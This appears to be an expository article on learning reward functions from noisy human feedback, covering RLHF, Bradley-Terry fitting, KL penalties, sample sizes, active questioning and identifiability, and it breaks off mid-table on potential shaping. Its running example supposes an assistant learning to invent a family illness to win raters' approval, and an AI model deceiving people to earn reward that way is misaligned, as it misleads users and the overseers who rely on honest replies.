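# Learning a Reward Function from Noisy Feedback

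## The problem and its terms

Reward learning is a way of training an agent towards a goal that is hard to write down. The designers put questions to a person or a stand-in and use the answers to estimate a function that scores behaviour. They then train the agent to score highly. Language model developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and researchers have also used it on simulated robots and video games. The answers contain some mistakes, and much of the theory concerns how those mistakes affect the agent.

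*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks an assistant how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One candidate response apologises, offers a reasonable explanation and promises a new date. Another tells the student to plead busyness, because "Professors have to deal with it." Almost anyone can pick the better response, but writing a formula for what makes it better is much harder. If the formula rewards apologies, the assistant will learn to grovel. If it rewards brevity, the rude reply wins. If it rewards sympathetic excuses, the assistant may invent a family illness in a warm, fluent reply, a possibility the paper's example does not include.

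### States, actions and rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets it out in full. A *state* is the situation the agent faces, and an *action* is what it does there. For the assistant, the state is the student's message and the action is a whole reply. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, which gives every possible action a probability in each state. A *reward function* r assigns a number to each action in each state. When the agent acts many times in a row, as in a video game, its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects, often with later ones discounted. The email takes a single step, so its return is just the reward.

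The *true reward*, r*, scores behaviour as the people concerned would want it scored. Nobody observes it, so the agent trains on an estimate of it, the *learned reward*, r̂.

For example, suppose r* is 2 for the honest reply, 1 for the rude one and −1 for the invented illness, and the assistant initially produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its expected true reward is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.6. The best policy always gives the honest reply and earns 2. The difference, 1.4, is the assistant's *regret*, the expected true reward it loses by following its own policy instead of the best one.

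### Two stages

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the learner collects M comparisons and fits r̂ to make the raters' answers as probable as possible. This requires a model of how answers depend on rewards, usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the better reply wins more often the wider the gap in reward. In the second stage, r̂ replaces the raters. The assistant writes replies, r̂ scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable.

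Having raters score every reply during training is impractical, mainly because of the cost. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out that direct human scoring is prohibitively expensive for reinforcement learning systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. When they used a fitted reward in place of the rater, they needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

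Separating the stages also helps with diagnosis. If the assistant starts inventing illnesses, its developers can check how r̂ scores such replies. The fault is in the reward if the score is high and in the policy training if it is low. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) list this as an advantage in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, along with being able to use a more capable agent in the same set-up. They add that the user only has to judge outcomes, such as whether a game was won, while the algorithm works out which of a thousand earlier moves led to the win.

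The learner picks r̂ because it predicts the raters' choices, but then uses it to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. Suppose the raters almost never saw a reply that invented an illness. Then r̂ could predict nearly all of their choices and still be badly wrong about such a reply. If r̂ scored it too high, training would push the policy toward it.

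Some methods overlap or combine the stages. Christiano and colleagues run them concurrently, so raters see the policy's newest behaviour while the reward is still changing. Direct preference optimisation, which Zeng and colleagues also cover, trains the policy on the comparisons in a single stage. It learns a reward only implicitly, inferring the reward gap between two replies from how far the policy has raised or lowered their probabilities.

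### Staying near the reference policy

The assistant does not start from nothing. It has already learned from a vast body of text and then from example answers, and the result serves as the *reference policy*, π0. Developers want to improve on π0 without wrecking it, so they charge the learner for moving away. The usual measure of the move is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π0(y)],

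where the sum runs over all replies y. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π piles probability onto replies that were rare under π0. The learner maximises the expected r̂ minus λ times this divergence, so that λ acts as a price. Alternatively it maximises the expected r̂ within a fixed budget, KL ≤ K.

Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution of the version with a divergence penalty. It multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(r̂/λ), then rescales so that the total is one. If λ = 1 and r̂ is perfect, the assistant's probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 become about 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, and its regret drops from 1.4 to about 0.57, for a divergence of 0.35. Giving the honest reply every time would remove the regret entirely, but the divergence would rise to log 5, or about 1.61, and the added penalty would outweigh the added reward. So even a perfect r̂ leaves some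 regret when the penalty is strong. Because the solution only reweights π0, a reply with probability zero under π0 stays at zero.

### What to ask, and who answers

Kaufmann and colleagues use the word *oracle* for whatever answers the learner's questions. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the oracle was a contractor who spent three to five seconds on the average question. The questions come in several forms.

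| Question | What the oracle does with the email | What it could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two replies | Picked the other one |
| Ranking | Puts several replies in order | Chosen any other order |
| Numerical score | Gives one reply a mark out of ten | Given any other mark |
| Demonstration | Writes the reply it would want | Written any other reply |
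| Correction | Edits the assistant's draft | Made any other edit |

The right-hand column follows *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats nearly every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options by someone who tends to choose options with higher true reward. Even switching off a robot counts as choosing "halt here" over "carry on". The weakness of this approach is that the set of options is often unknown. It is known when a person compares two replies on a screen, but with a demonstration the learner has to assume what else the person could have written, and a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward.

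Pairwise comparison is among the most common questions put to raters because, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, a mark out of ten depends on an unstated baseline that drifts, whereas a comparison puts the baseline on the screen. Each answer carries little information. A full ranking carries more but takes the rater more effort. Demonstrations are richer still, but somebody has to be able to give a good one, the learner struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Raters also need an alternative to choosing one option. Christiano and colleagues let them call two options equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair was discarded.

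Feedback no longer comes only from people. Preference data is still used to train frontier models, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists it among the text used in reinforcement learning. But human judgement is slow and expensive. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a review of methods for models that handle both images and text, treats human judgement as the gold standard. It presents feedback from another AI model as a cheaper, more scalable alternative, but one that introduces the judging model's own biases and limits.

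An AI judge often works from written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a rubric lists the criteria, the judge scores the reply on each, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. A rubric for the email might ask whether the reply apologises, whether the reason is true and whether it names a date. Some developers instead write a fixed set of principles, called a constitution, and apply it to every prompt.

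The remaining option is to check answers automatically, for instance by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against tests. *RLBFF* (2025), from a team at Nvidia, names human feedback and such verifiable rewards as the two main forms of reinforcement learning after a model's initial training. It argues that human judgements usually lack explicit criteria and that automatic checks only measure correctness. A program cannot verify, for example, that an email to a professor is tactful.

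An oracle that takes a fraction of a second per check can mark every attempt, and the learner can use its output as r̂ without fitting a reward function. Many systems combine several sources of feedback. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns to write rubrics from the sum of three signals. The model gains reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected, it loses a point if the rubric fails a format check, and an AI judge scores the rubric's quality, for example from 0 to 4. Only the ranking signal comes directly from human comparisons, so a good part of what the model learns is how to score well with the AI judge.

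### Noise and systematic error

An oracle can err in two ways. The first is *noise*, which is random. A rater might misread a reply or click the wrong button, but would have answered correctly on another day. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this when fitting their reward model by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however easy the question. Taking the majority answer of several raters reduces noise. If each rater independently picks the wrong reply one time in five, a majority of eleven raters picks it only about 1.2% of the time.

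*Systematic error* pushes answers in the same direction each time. Suppose the raters cannot tell that the family illness is invented, and 60% of them prefer that reply to the honest one because it reads more warmly. A majority of eleven raters then picks the wrong reply about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time. Collecting more answers therefore makes the learner more confident in the wrong preference.

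A bias in human feedback can also help by accident. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The game's own score is a poor guide for a beginner, since random driving seldom gets past anyone. The agent trained on the raters' feedback did better than a standard algorithm trained on the real score, though there is no guarantee that other biases will help.

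Disagreement between people can look like noise. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts a small experiment in which two judges compared pork roasts from hogs on three different diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, the other in 7 of 10. When their choices are pooled, the diets look fairly similar, with 8, 12 and 10 wins. Each judge made only 15 comparisons, which is little evidence about pork, but the problem is general. If the judges have different tastes, neither has made a mistake, and a single r̂ cannot represent both.

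### Where the method came from

The statistics used in reward learning are older than reward learning itself. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and M. E. Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it took their name. Bradley came to the problem through taste and smell, which have no natural measuring scale and tire quickly, so it makes sense to offer very few samples at a time. One taste test in Bradley's chapter made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. Two of the versions were never compared with each other, but the fitted model still placed all four on one scale, which gave a prediction for the untested pair. Reward learning likewise fits a scale to comparisons and uses it to predict the results of comparisons nobody was asked to make.

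In reinforcement learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked how to recover a reward function by watching an agent that already behaves optimally, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, without identifying that reward.

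Two groups independently introduced learning from preferences between behaviours to reinforcement learning in 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, with people choosing between video clips one or two seconds long. A year later Leike and colleagues made it the centre of a research programme on agent alignment, the problem of getting agents to behave as their users intend. They described the two stages as learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it, and based the programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They considered one agent and one user, and expressly left aside whose preferences an agent should learn when there are many users.

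## Estimating a reward from noisy answers

An oracle that errs only at random is the easiest kind to learn from. If the learner also models the errors correctly, enough answers to suitable questions will bring r̂ as close to r* as needed, apart from some ambiguities that no amount of data removes. The number of answers required depends mainly on how close the options are in reward and on which questions the learner asks.

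### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the oracle prefers option a to option b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(r*(a) − r*(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Two options with equal rewards split the answers evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better option 73% of them, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The learner does not know r*, so it looks for the rewards that make the answers it received as probable as possible. The probability of all M answers is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

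ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

with one term for each comparison. The r that maximises ℓ is the maximum likelihood estimate, r̂.

A small case is easy to fit by hand. Suppose raters compare three new drafts, A, B and C, of the email to the professor, judging each pair 15 times.

| Pair | Observed wins | Wins expected under the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 11–4 | 10–5 |
| B against C | 11–4 | 10–5 |
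| A against C | 11–4 | 12–3 |

The derivative of ℓ is zero when each draft's total number of wins equals the total that the model predicts. A won 22 comparisons, B won 15 and C won 8. If each reward is written as the logarithm of a positive strength w, A beats B with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 match all three totals. With these strengths, A should beat B in two thirds of their 15 comparisons and C in four fifths, which makes 10 + 12 = 22 wins. The same calculation gives 5 + 10 = 15 for B and 3 + 5 = 8 for C. The fitted rewards are the logarithms of the strengths, which are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

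When the strengths are harder to guess, a simple iteration finds them. It starts every strength at 1, and each round replaces each strength with the draft's total wins divided by the sum, over the draft's opponents, of 15 / (own strength + opponent's strength). Here the first three rounds give ratios of 2.75 : 1.88 : 1, 3.50 : 2.04 : 1, and 3.76 : 2.03 : 1, and further rounds converge to 4 : 2 : 1.

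The fitted rewards do not exactly match the score of any single pair. Taken alone, a score of 11–4 implies a gap of log(11/4), or 1.01. But if A were 1.01 above B and B were 1.01 above C, then A would be 2.02 above C, and C would be expected to win only about 2 of its 15 comparisons with A, but it won 4. The fitted rewards balance the three scores and have a log-likelihood of −26.60, compared with −27.35 for rewards that match the A–B and B–C scores exactly and −31.19 for three equal rewards. So the answers about B and C help determine the estimate for A.

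Adding 10 to all three rewards would not change any of the probabilities. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, only the differences between scores have meaning. Software therefore uses a convention to set their overall level. The method for training coding agents in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) re-centres the scores after each step of the fit.

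If A had won all 30 of its comparisons, ℓ would keep rising as r(A) grew, and the maximum likelihood estimate would be infinite. The coding-agent method avoids this by subtracting a penalty for large scores from ℓ. It compares an agent's runs at one task, within groups of runs that had the same outcome, and fits scores to the results. It schedules the larger groups like a Swiss chess tournament, with a limited number of rounds, so eight runs need 20 comparisons instead of the full 28.

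### What noise costs

Suppose two options have rewards 0.2 apart. Each answer favours the better one with probability σ(0.2), about 55%. How many answers must a learner collect before a majority vote identifies the better option with 95% confidence?

If each answer is right with probability p, the number of right answers out of M has mean Mp and standard deviation √(Mp(1 − p)). The majority is right 95% of the time when the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above M/2, which requires

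M ≈ 2.71 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

For p = 0.55 this comes to about 270 answers. When the gap is small, p − ½ is about a quarter of the gap, so the formula simplifies to roughly 10.8 divided by the gap squared, and halving the gap quadruples the number of answers needed.

Some answers may be unrelated to the options, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. If a share s of the answers is random, p becomes (1 − s)σ(gap) + s/2, and the number of answers needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − s)².

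| Reward gap | Better option preferred | Answers needed | With 10% random answers | With 50% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 10 | 13 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 42 | 53 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 270 | 334 | 1,090 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1,080 | 1,340 | 4,330 |

If raters answer one question in ten at random, the learner therefore needs about a quarter more answers. Close calls increase the number needed much more. But choosing the worse of two options 0.2 apart loses only 0.2 in true reward, so a learner that only wants a good policy can often leave such pairs unsettled.

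### Sharing evidence between questions

Asking raters 270 questions about one pair of emails is impractical, and a language model must score replies that no rater has seen. Answers about one pair must therefore help the learner score other replies. Theoretical work usually describes each reply by a list of d numbers, its *features* φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r*(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y), for prompt x and reply y. For a language model, the features could be the activations that feed its last layer. The learner then estimates only the d weights in θ*.

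Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ in this setting. In its simplest form, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² M)).

C is a fixed constant and γ depends on the range of the rewards. Each question the oracle answered compares two replies. If v is the difference between their features, the matrix Σ is the average of vvᵀ over all M questions. The square of the left-hand side is therefore the mean squared error in the predicted reward gap over these questions.

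The error falls at the rate familiar from statistics. Four times as many comparisons halve the error, and with twice as many features, it takes twice as many comparisons to reach the same error. Zhu and colleagues point out that, by a known lower-bound argument, this rate is the best possible.

The bound's limitation is that it measures error only along features on which the compared replies differ. Suppose replies have two features, warmth and honesty, and the raters only compare replies that are equally honest. However large M becomes, Σ is zero in the honesty direction, and the bound doesn't limit the error in the honesty weight. Now suppose that 10 questions in every 1,000 compare replies that differ by one unit in honesty alone, while the others compare replies that differ by one unit in warmth alone. The entry of Σ for honesty is then 0.01, so the bound on the honesty weight is about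 ten times looser than the one on the warmth weight. The same problem arises when each option has its own reward instead of features. If the raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare an option from one pair with an option from the other, the two pairs have no common scale. A chain of comparisons connecting all the options is enough to create one, as in Bradley's taste test.

The constant γ is where the range of the rewards enters. If the features have length at most L and the weights have length at most B, no reward is larger than LB, and

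1/γ = 2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB).

The factor 1/γ is about 5 when LB = 1, about 22 when LB = 3 and about 150 when LB = 5. Because the error is proportional to 1/γ, the guarantee for LB = 5 needs nearly 900 times as many comparisons as the one for LB = 1. It needs so many because the learner gets very little information from lopsided questions. The worse option wins about once in 150 comparisons when the gap is 5 and about once in 400 when it is 6, so a learner that sees the better option win 100 times out of 100 cannot tell the two gaps apart. The information an answer gives about the size of the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when the options tie. The 900-fold figure is a worst case, though, since it assumes every question is as lopsided as the range allows.

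Pukdee and colleagues extend this account from weighted sums to any reward model, including neural networks. They bound the share of pairs that r̂ orders correctly using two quantities. The *margin* is the size of the true reward gaps, which matters because a moderate error cannot reverse a wide gap. *Connectivity* is low when two reward functions can agree on almost all the questions the oracle answered and still differ on the replies that matter later. For weighted sums, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix like Σ.

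They also measured both quantities on real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instruction-following. Another reward model labeled the test comparisons.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
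| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, which has little to do with the test questions, and models trained on them did worst despite the datasets' wide margins. Accuracy followed connectivity only loosely, since the safety dataset with lower connectivity did slightly better. Four datasets show little more than that margin alone does not predict accuracy. In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but that high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing questions to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

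A small error in this sense does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the maximum likelihood estimate can stay poor no matter how many answers there are. They also prove that pessimism, which scores each reply by the lowest reward consistent with the data, can prevent this.

### Rankings, marks and probabilities over rewards

Raters who have read four replies can often rank all of them with little extra effort. The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the Bradley-Terry model to this case. The oracle picks a best option from the whole set, with probabilities proportional to exp(r*). It then sets that option aside and picks the best of the rest in the same way, until none remain. The probability of a ranking y₁, y₂, …, y_K is

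P = Π exp(r*(y_k)) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(r*(y_j)),

where the product runs over the positions k. If the true strengths of the three email drafts are 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. The reverse ranking has probability 1/7 × 1/3, or about 5%. With two options the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again.

For InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI broke each ranking of K replies into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry model as if a rater had judged each pair separately. Zhu and colleagues show that this method and the full Plackett-Luce likelihood both converge on the true weights, but that the full likelihood has lower variance when there is plenty of data. The pairwise method has higher variance because it treats the pairs as independent. Three independent comparisons between the drafts would produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B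 beats C and C beats A or the reverse, about 18% of the time. A ranking can never contain a cycle, so the pairwise method assigns probability to outcomes that cannot occur. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for moderate amounts of data is worse for the full likelihood, with a factor of K⁴ under the square root, but they think this comes from a loose proof. They also restrict themselves to small K, citing advice that people should rank no more than seven options.

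Some oracles return a number instead of a choice. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2026) studies an oracle that returns the reward plus random error with mean zero. The learner fits r̂ by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and reported rewards. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this is maximum likelihood again. The oracle also accepts part of a reply and returns the average reward over the ways the reference policy might finish it, plus error. Depending on how noisy these marks are, the learner may need fewer or more of them than comparisons. If they have a standard deviation of 1 on the reward scale, distinguishing two options whose rewards differ by 0.2 takes about 135 marks for each, or 270 in total, the same as the number of comparisons. If the standard deviation is a half, about 68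 marks in total are enough.

A single r̂ conceals how sure the learner is. The Bayesian alternative keeps a probability for every candidate reward and updates all of them after each answer. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), the reward has parameters w, and the update is

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × Π P(answer k | question k, w).

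The prior p(w) represents the designers' initial beliefs, and P is a model such as Bradley-Terry. Suppose the learner knows that the rewards of A and B differ by 0.2 but gives even odds on which is better. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(0.2), or 1.22, and each vote for B divides them by 1.22. When one option leads by 15 votes, the odds in its favour reach 20 to 1 and the learner can stop. This takes about 136 answers on average, half as many as the fixed vote needed, because the learner stops early when the votes clearly favour one option. The saving depends on knowing the gap in advance. A learner that does not know the gap could keep asking about a near-tie indefinitely, so it needs a limit on the number of questions.

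The method is harder to use at scale. Ellis and colleagues sample from the distribution over w, and they leave extending the method to very large neural networks for future work.

### Choosing the questions

Some learners can choose which comparisons to ask for instead of relying on those already available. Statisticians call this *experimental design*, and machine learning researchers call it *active learning*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes both, including methods that choose the annotator as well as the question.

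The error bound suggests a simple rule, which Zhu and colleagues mention. The learner should ask about the pair whose feature difference v is most poorly covered so far, as measured by vᵀΣ⁻¹v. In the warmth and honesty example, a question about honesty scores 100 and one about warmth scores about 1, so the learner would ask about honesty until the two were in balance.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a coverage rule wastes questions. Suppose the learner estimates one reward gap as 2.0, give or take 1.5, and another as 0.1, give or take 0.4. A coverage rule would ask about the first because its interval is wider. But that whole interval lies above zero, so the learner already knows which reply is better, while the second interval includes zero. Zhao and Jun therefore score each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the absolute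 value of the estimated gap. The first pair scores −0.5 and the second 0.3, so the learner asks about the second.

Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer questions than a coverage rule. Take d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap ε. A coverage rule keeps all the intervals equally narrow, so it asks as many questions about each easy pair as about the hard one, and the total grows as d/ε². With Zhao and Jun's rule, it grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 questions against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They prove that, for a more elaborate version of the method, the leading term in the number of questions is within a constant factor of the least possible, although that factor grows with the range of rewards. The confidence intervals are only valid if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions, so this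 version has to finish by asking the oracle all its questions again and fitting the final reward to the new answers.

Zhao and Jun aim to put every pair in the right order. This standard is demanding because most of the questions go to the pairs where a mistake matters least. They leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

Close pairs may also be poor questions to ask people. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) treats ambiguous comparisons as inherently unreliable and accounts for the oracle's confidence when modelling the answers. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, this is not a problem, because the model already allows for near-random answers to near-ties, and those answers still tell the learner most about the size of a gap. But real people may be less consistent on close pairs than the model predicts. Results from a simulated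 human and robot in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) support asking about close pairs. Noise raised the number of questions the learner needed, but it also increased the relative advantage of choosing questions actively, which was largest where the reward gaps were small. The simulated oracle follows a known rule, so these results cannot establish how people behave.

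Another approach is to ask only questions whose answers could change the agent's behaviour. Before Ellis and colleagues, the leading method chose the question whose answer would give the most information about the parameters w. Ellis and colleagues object that many values of w lead to the same behaviour, so the learner may ask questions that only distinguish between those values. In their method, the designers choose a measure of how well two reward functions agree, such as whether they rank behaviours alike. The learner then picks the question that would, on average, produce the most agreement between two rewards drawn at random from its updated distribution. Once all the plausible rewards agree, further questions have no value, even if the learner is still unsure of w.

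Ellis and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose answers matched their own rewards about 95% of the time. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to learn where a patient wanted a spoon. The learner asked its questions using one make of arm, but the reward had to work on another. In the second, the learner asked about posts from a Reddit forum about pets, and the reward had to carry over to a forum about philosophy. The new method beat the information-based one in both experiments, and by up to 85% in learning rewards that transferred to a new setting. Part of the gain came from telling the learner in advance what the target setting looked like.

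*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies the idea to medical treatments that affect several outcomes at once. The learner asks clinicians which combination of outcomes they prefer, choosing the comparison expected to reveal most about the proportion of patients of a given type for whom the treatment gives the preferred result. That proportion alone determines the best treatment policy, so the learner doesn't need to estimate the clinicians' preferences in full.

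Under stronger assumptions, the number of questions need not depend on how good the policy has to be. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) considers an oracle that labels actions good or bad and may err at random. The agent first explores its environment without any reward. It then lists actions to ask about, each time adding the one on which two models can differ most while still roughly agreeing on the actions already listed. It questions the oracle only after the list is complete. The number of questions depends on the length of the task and the complexity of the reward, but the same questions are enough whether the policy must be within 10% of the best or within 0.1%. This is possible because the paper assumes that the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by at least a fixed amount on every question. An oracle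 that is right 80% of the time on each question satisfies this. The reward is always 0 or 1, so a learner that has every label right has no remaining error in the reward to reduce. If rewards are real-valued and can be arbitrarily close together, the number of questions again grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

Sometimes the learner cannot identify what it needs feedback on until it has improved. Nishikawa and Suzuki model a reasoning task in which each step of progress reveals the next difficulty, as when a mathematician finds the right theorem and only then discovers what it takes to apply it. They write the reward as a sum of parts with decreasing weights, each visible only within a small region of the one before. A learner that always draws its replies from the reference policy almost never reaches the deeper regions, but one that draws them from its own improving policy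 reaches them step by step.

The difference is large when the weights shrink as 1/i² and the penalty λ for leaving π0 is weak. For a fixed number of prompts, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of the adaptive learner falls as n^(−1/5) after n marks from the oracle. The regret of a learner that samples only from the reference policy cannot fall faster than 1/log n. Halving the regret reached with a million marks takes about 32 million marks at the adaptive rate and about a trillion at the logarithmic rate. The lower bound holds even if the oracle makes no errors, so in this setting poor coverage does more damage than noise. But the reward was built to have this structure, and it is not clear how many real tasks resemble it.

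### When a finite number of answers is enough

All these sample sizes assume that the reward has a limited number of features or is restricted in some similar way. Without any restriction, learning can fail altogether. If every prompt has its own two candidate replies, and knowing the right choice for one prompt doesn't help predict the right choice for another, no finite set of answers helps with a new prompt.

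Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, find the exact boundary in a simplified setting. Each reply is either good or bad, and r* belongs to a known class of reward functions. For each training prompt, the learner sees several replies from the reference policy and is told, without error, which are good. For a new prompt, it draws k fresh replies from the reference policy and has to pick a good one.

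Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can reach any desired accuracy from a finite number of training examples if and only if the class of reward functions has a finite *alignment dimension*. This dimension is defined using lists of questions, each consisting of a prompt and two replies. For a list of n questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to label one reply in each pair good and the other bad. The class *shatters* the list if, for every such labeling, it contains a reward function that produces that labeling. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list that the class shatters.

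For example, the alignment dimension is finite if good replies are those whose d features have a weighted sum above some threshold. The first reply in a pair can then be good and the second bad only if the weighted sum of their feature differences is positive. By a standard result, linear functions of d features can produce all 2ⁿ patterns of signs for n pairs only if n is at most d. The alignment dimension is therefore at most d, the number of features, which also appears in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

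The proof also gives a method. The learner uses the training data to build a comparator, a function that takes two replies and picks the good one when exactly one of them is good. Given a new prompt, the learner compares every pair among k candidates and returns the reply with the most wins. If b of the candidates are bad and the comparator makes no mistakes on mixed pairs, every good reply wins at least b times, while a bad reply can beat only the other b − 1 bad ones. There must be enough candidates that at least one is probably good. If the reference policy produces a good reply 20% of the time and the learner may fail on 5% of prompts, 19 candidates are enough. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of training prompts that suffices is then proportional to k² times the dimension, divided by the failure rate.

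Comparing replies can be much easier than scoring them. Hanneke and colleagues give an example in which each prompt has a numbered list of replies. The replies up to some number are good and the later ones are bad, but the cut-off varies unpredictably between prompts. No learner can determine whether reply 4 is good on a new prompt, but the lowest-numbered candidate is always good if any candidate is. The alignment dimension is zero, and the learner needs no training data. A learner that first fitted a good-or-bad reward and then looked for a reply it marked as good would fail, however many examples it had. A real-valued reward that decreased with the reply's number would work here, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued rewards can work in general.

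The theorem assumes error-free labels, so it doesn't quantify the effect of noise. Random errors alone would not move the boundary if the learner could ask the oracle the same question repeatedly and each answer were right at least, say, 80% of the time. The learner could take a majority vote on every label, and the number of repeats would need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. This argument fails when options can be arbitrarily close in reward, because the number of repeats needed then has no upper limit. Hanneke and colleagues leave the case of real-valued rewards and preference labels as an open problem.

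## What the answers cannot reveal even with unlimited data

More answers reduce random error, but some uncertainty about r* remains no matter how many the learner collects. Comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards, for example, but this is harmless because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which email draft is best. Other ambiguities can lead the agent to the wrong policy, even when the learner models the oracle correctly.

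### When two rewards count as the same

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward into data. For comparisons, f(r) lists, for each pair of options, how often the oracle would prefer one to the other if the true reward were r. A learner with unlimited data knows f(r*), where r* is the true reward, but it cannot tell r* from any other reward r with f(r) = f(r*). The reward is identifiable from that source only if no such r exists.

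If two rewards produce the same data, no calculation on that data can tell them apart. But the designers rarely need the true reward r* itself. They usually want the best policy, g(r*). The ambiguity is harmless if every reward with f(r) = f(r*) also has g(r) = g(r*), where f(r) is the data that r produces. Skalse and colleagues work out, for many kinds of data and many uses, which changes to the reward make no difference.

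### Potential shaping

Suppose a robot in a hall can reach its charging dock through the kitchen or the garden, and discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step. The kitchen route gives rewards of 0 and then 10, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The garden route gives rewards of 2 and then 5, for a return of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5.

Now give each place a number Φ, its *potential*, with Φ = 0 wherever the task ends. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

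r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is 1 in the hall, 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the garden and at the dock, the rewards change as follows.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Kitchen to dock | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
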